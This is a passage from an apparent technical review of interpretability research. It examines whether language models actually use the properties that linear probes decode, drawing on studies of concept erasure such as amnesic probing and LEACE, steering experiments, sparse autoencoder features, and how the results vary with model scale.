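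The fairest comparison gives the probe and the output-based method the same labels. A researcher could use the probe's training set to fit a small classifier to the answer's probability, its length and the model's reply to a direct question. Probes on larger models may need fewer labels, as Wu and Wei found, so it also makes sense to measure the gap between the probe and the classifier at several label counts.

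The remaining possibility is that the model holds information it doesn't express. Gekhman and colleagues have the best evidence for this, since their probe beat three ways of eliciting the answer on facts that weren't in the probe's training data. The evidence that such information grows with scale is much weaker, because it rests mainly on Li and Kim's last-layer probes. Repeating their comparison on the same nine Pythia sizes, but with each model's best layer and a trained classifier on the output side, would show whether the probe's lead still grows with scale.

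## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A model may represent a property without using it, so researchers test for use by removing or altering the property in the model's representation and observing the output. Almost any damage to a representation makes a model's answers worse, so the result is evidence of use only if the output changes in the way they would expect from losing or altering that property.

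### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the control version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of sentence pairs of mixed tense.

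The probes, which were small MLPs, then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one recurrent network, they were 82.9% accurate when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% accurate when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Results were similar when the probes had to tell whether a sentence's subject or object was plural, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 points between the two versions of a network.

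Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With randomly initialised embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it stayed above chance and nearly the same in both versions. The control was imperfect. The automatic tense labels matched those of an established benchmark on only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past" data.

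In a cleaner test, a model had to say whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they varied the width of the model's hidden state from 10 to 600, accuracy on this toy task stayed about the same, but the probe detected the "c" less well in narrower models. If language models behave similarly, larger ones will give better probe scores for many properties partly because their representations have room for information that the task doesn't need.

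### Removing a property from BERT

The simplest way to remove what a probe reads is to delete the probe's direction from every representation, as Li and Kim deleted other properties from their grammaticality direction. The probe then gives every input the same score, but a new probe may still find the property elsewhere. In the earlier six-point example, the true statements are at (4, 3), (−1, −2) and (3, −1), and the false ones are at the same coordinates with the signs reversed. Deleting the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), leaves only each point's position along the diagonal (1, 1), and a second probe can still classify four of the six correctly.

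In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. They removed six properties from the last layer of BERT, one at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

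| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words correct, random removal (%) | Words correct, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
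| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

With nothing removed, BERT got 94% of the words right, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict. Removing phrase boundaries from the last layer did not lower this accuracy, although a probe could decode them well. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed the boundaries from a middle layer, predictions got somewhat worse.

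To remove grammatical links in the top row, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations. The random control, which deleted the same number of random directions, caused an 82-point drop, so only the remaining five points of the top row's 87-point drop are evidence about grammar.

The evidence is much stronger for the 12 parts of speech, where random removal lowered accuracy by 4 points and removing the property lowered it by 32. The mistakes also had the expected form. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, and the model replaced function words with content words, such as "rotate" for "and". When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct tags back as an extra input and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 97%. For grammatical links it recovered to only 74%, so removing them had destroyed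 other information too.

They also report almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words. With only six properties, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, and the importance scores depend on how many directions the procedure deleted. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy can fail to reflect importance.

### A smaller edit

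Deleting hundreds of directions is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, by any of the usual training losses, exactly when all classes have the same mean representation. It then derives the smallest edit of this kind that makes the means equal. For two classes, this is

h′ = h − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where d is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of all the representations. The fraction is a rescaled version of the corrected mass-mean probe's score. LEACE moves each point parallel to the line between the class means until that score is zero.

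For the six points, d runs along the first coordinate. LEACE keeps the second coordinate, y, and replaces the first with 0.79y, its best linear prediction from y, so (4, 3) becomes (2.36, 3). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the means equal, but it would remove the part that y predicts and raise the average squared change from 5.8 to 8.7.

To remove information about 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT, while the repeated-classifier method removed 360 and still left some of the information. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses this information. The repeated-classifier method did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect the loss of hundreds of dimensions more than the loss of part-of-speech information.

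### Checking the removal

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal class means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every negative example, 1 for 90% of positive examples and −9 for the other 10%. Both classes have a mean score of 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. A study that reports AUROC should therefore also fit a new probe after the removal and report that probe's AUROC.

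LEACE also leaves nonlinear traces, which the model's later layers may be able to use. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one layer at a time and probed the layers after it. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. If the output hardly changes after a removal, the model may have recovered the property and used it anyway.

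The random control needs more care than it usually gets. In a model with a width of 4,096, 17 random directions contain on average 0.4% of a vector's squared length, while the 17 directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more. A control that matches only the number of directions can therefore make a much smaller change than the one under test. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by rescaling each random change to the same length as the change under test.

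Even changes of equal length can have very different effects. The unembedding is the matrix that turns a model's final representation into logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token. In ten models, Xu changed the representation only along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least. The logits moved less than under random changes of equal length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average, because these directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates. After "She poured the milk into the", slightly raising the logit for "cup" relative to "glass" can change the prediction, but adding the same large amount to every logit has no effect on it. Xu infers that keeping an edit small, as LEACE does, may not protect the model's other abilities, but did not test this on LEACE.

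Side effects therefore need to be measured separately, as *LEACE* does on short biographies. After the method removed gender from BERT's representations, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Swapping one direction for another

Researchers can also steer a model, which means pushing its representations towards a different value of the property, as Marks and Tegmark did with truth. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, did something similar with categories that contain one another, such as Paris, France and Europe. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they computed

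h′ = h + β‖h‖ (v(Germany) − v(France))

at every layer, where h is the representation of "Paris", each v is a direction of length 1 for membership of that country, and β sets the strength. The swap counts as a success if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

They found the directions by using a linear map to approximate how the model gets from an item to its category. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct category 75% of the time and swaps succeeded 56% of the time, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Random changes of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time.

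The success rate depended heavily on how the direction was found. Swaps succeeded 35% of the time with directions from a linear support vector machine, but only 16% of the time with the average representation of each category's members, which is close to a mass-mean probe. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the direction was a poor one. A successful swap is stronger evidence, but it shows that the model responds to changes along the direction, not whether its ordinary computation depends on it.

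Sakata and colleagues also checked for unwanted changes. An edit that moves Tokyo from Japan to China, for example, should leave it in Asia. In such tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed as intended 42% of the time and the broader regions stayed correct 85% of the time. The second figure is meaningful only alongside the first, because an edit that had no effect would also leave the regions correct. The averaging method kept the regions correct slightly more often (87%) but changed the country in only 29% of cases.

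### A correct probe on a wrong answer

When a model answers wrongly but a probe recovers the right answer from its activations, the model may have had the information and failed to use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) claim that this happens in what they call procedural hallucinations, where a model fails to report a value that its prompt contains.

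In the main task, a prompt sets one key to "apple" and, after some filler text, another key to "banana". After more filler, it asks for the value of the first key. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of the questions correctly. When it chose the wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, the probe's recovery rate was 39.0%. In a second task, which gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first, the rate was 35.4% with 256 tokens and 12.4% with 512.

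The 2% baseline is too low. The prompt assigns only two values to keys, so a probe that detected those two values could be right about half the time by picking one. In the second task, the same strategy would be right a third of the time, and neither probe score is clearly above that. The 73.9% score is still well above half, but a probe might exceed half by learning that the word the model is about to say is wrong, since the model made an error in every one of the probe's examples.

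*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) raises a more general objection. Suppose the correct answer is A or B, equally often, and the final representation records which. The logits for A and B are (0, −2) when A is correct and (0, −1) when B is correct. The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is correct, while a probe on the representation is right in all of those cases. But the second logit also identifies the correct answer perfectly. The information therefore reaches the output and raises the probability of B from 12% to 27%, but A still ranks first.

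Karim and colleagues compared their probe only with the model's chosen word, so their result can't distinguish this case from one in which the information never reaches the logits. They also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones and found that late attention layers tended to restore the right answer and late MLPs to corrupt it, which is evidence about how the error arises. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. Restating the value puts the answer closer to the question, so this shows that distance matters but not that the model already held the answer.

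A direct test is to train one decoder on the final representation and another on the logits, then compare them on the model's errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that pair six names with six tasks and ask for one of them. At the end of training, the two decoders had almost the same loss on 193 errors. The logit decoder's loss was 0.007 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher.

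This is weak evidence that the logits keep all the information, because neither decoder worked well. On the errors, the decoder using the representation was right 14.0% of the time and the one using the logits 18.1%, while random guessing among the six tasks would give 16.7%. The decoders had only 20 training examples per class and were tested on new wording. In another test in the study, on the same model, a probe at a chosen layer was right on 225 of 272 errors. In 78 of those cases, the model gave the correct task at least a one-in-six probability.

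Another test had six models track a variable's value through Python programs. When the models made errors, probes recovered the value far more often than chance, but they never did better than the logits. Running the same comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, with the logits of its 50 candidates, would show whether Karim and colleagues' result still holds.

### Steering Pythia towards the right task

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to repair the errors. They shifted the representation by half its length, away from the task the model named and towards either the correct task or the one the probe decoded. The table shows how many errors each shift repaired, with a random shift of the same length as a control.

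| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired, correct target | Repaired, probe's target | Repaired, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

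By step 8,000, pushing the 1.4B model towards the correct task already repaired 80% of its errors, but pushing it towards the task the probe predicted repaired only 19%. Most of the later improvement with the probe's target may therefore come from better decoding rather than a change in how the model uses the direction. In the 6.9B model, repairs with the correct target also rose a lot after step 8,000, so both the decoding and the model's use of the direction probably changed.

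The repair count leaves out correct answers that steering turned wrong. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's target repaired 56 answers but lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy over all questions from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe direction may mix parts that influence the model with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each representation approximately as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

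h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is active for this input. Training keeps most fᵢ at zero, so each input activates only a few features.

They used a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a dictionary of 16,384 features, and instructed the model to answer falsely when judging factual statements. They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction dᵢ aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to the feature's activation fᵢ. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

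The researchers then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer flipped between true and false.

| What they removed | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Features the logits were most sensitive to | 5.4 |
| Features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6 |
| Random features | 0.8 |
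| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't simply a breakdown of its output. The size of the change didn't explain them either. The features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the representation's length and those high in both rankings made up only 5.7%, but removing the second group flipped twice as many answers.

Removing the whole probe direction flipped more answers than removing any set of 16 features, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour, and the split is less sharp than the study's title suggests. The probe's weights alone did not identify the influential features, mainly because they don't reflect how active each feature is. A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, so a perfectly aligned feature that is rarely active contributes almost nothing. Removing features selected by both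 activation and alignment flipped nearly as many answers as removing the full direction.

The random control is also weak, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive for any given input and removing them changes nothing. On statements not used for the rankings, removing features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%. This gap is much smaller than in the main comparison. Since the study covers one layer of one model, it can't show whether the overlap between the rankings changes with model size.

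### Does use change with scale?

The widest comparison of model sizes is in *LEACE*, which removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL, an older method, also makes the class means equal but changes the representations more.

| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
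|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt every model far more than removing random directions, so models of all these sizes probably use it. Whether larger models depend on it more is unclear, because results differ between the two removal methods, LEACE and SAL. In LLaMA, the damage grows with size under LEACE but not under SAL, while in Pythia it grows steadily under SAL but not under LEACE.

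Missing part-of-speech information also doesn't explain all of the damage. Guessing each token from its overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's test text, and three of the four Pythia models had a higher loss than that after LEACE. A model without part-of-speech information could still predict from token frequencies, so the removal must have disrupted something else. The random control can't correct for this extra damage unless its changes are equally large.

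Steering gives different results. Sakata and colleagues compared two model sizes from each of two families, using items that all four models placed correctly without intervention. The averages below are across their five subject areas.

| Model | Category decoded correctly | Successful swaps | Decoded, organisms only | Swaps, organisms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
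| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the categories of organisms are almost as easy to decode as in Qwen3 8B, but swaps succeed only a third as often. The larger model may rely on these directions less, or it may spread the information over more routes, so pushing along one direction has less effect. The settings could also matter. Sakata and colleagues chose them for the best average of decoding and steering, so settings that decoded well could be chosen even if they steered poorly. They tested only two sizes per family, and the two Llama models come from different releases, so there is too little evidence to call this a trend.

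In the Pythia binding study, the main difference is between small models and the rest. Probes on the middle layer of the 160M and 410M models ended training close to the one-in-six baseline, while those on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models reached between 0.65 and 0.71. Above 1B, there is little sign that larger models make more use of what the probes read. At the end of training, a push towards the correct task repaired 89% of errors in the 1.4B model and 87% in the 6.9B model, and both models had 32% accuracy without the push.

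*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) introduced Subspace PGA, a measure that needs no intervention, and found a change between the same two sizes. Subspace PGA tests whether distances between a layer's representations match distances along the directions the unembedding reads more closely than they match distances along the same number of random directions. In Pythia models with a width of up to 1,024, late layers gradually lost this match during training, even as the models' predictions improved. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it.

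The 1B model is wider than the 410M model (2,048 versus 1,024) but has fewer layers, so width is a more likely explanation than depth for both changes. Removing a few dominant directions restored the match in the smaller models, so the structure was still there, and the lost match doesn't mean that they stopped using the information. Xu has since rewritten the paper, and the abstract and conclusions of the November version no longer include the claim about scale. The new version also finds that distance is a poor guide to what changes a prediction, which is another reason not to judge use by a measure based on distances.
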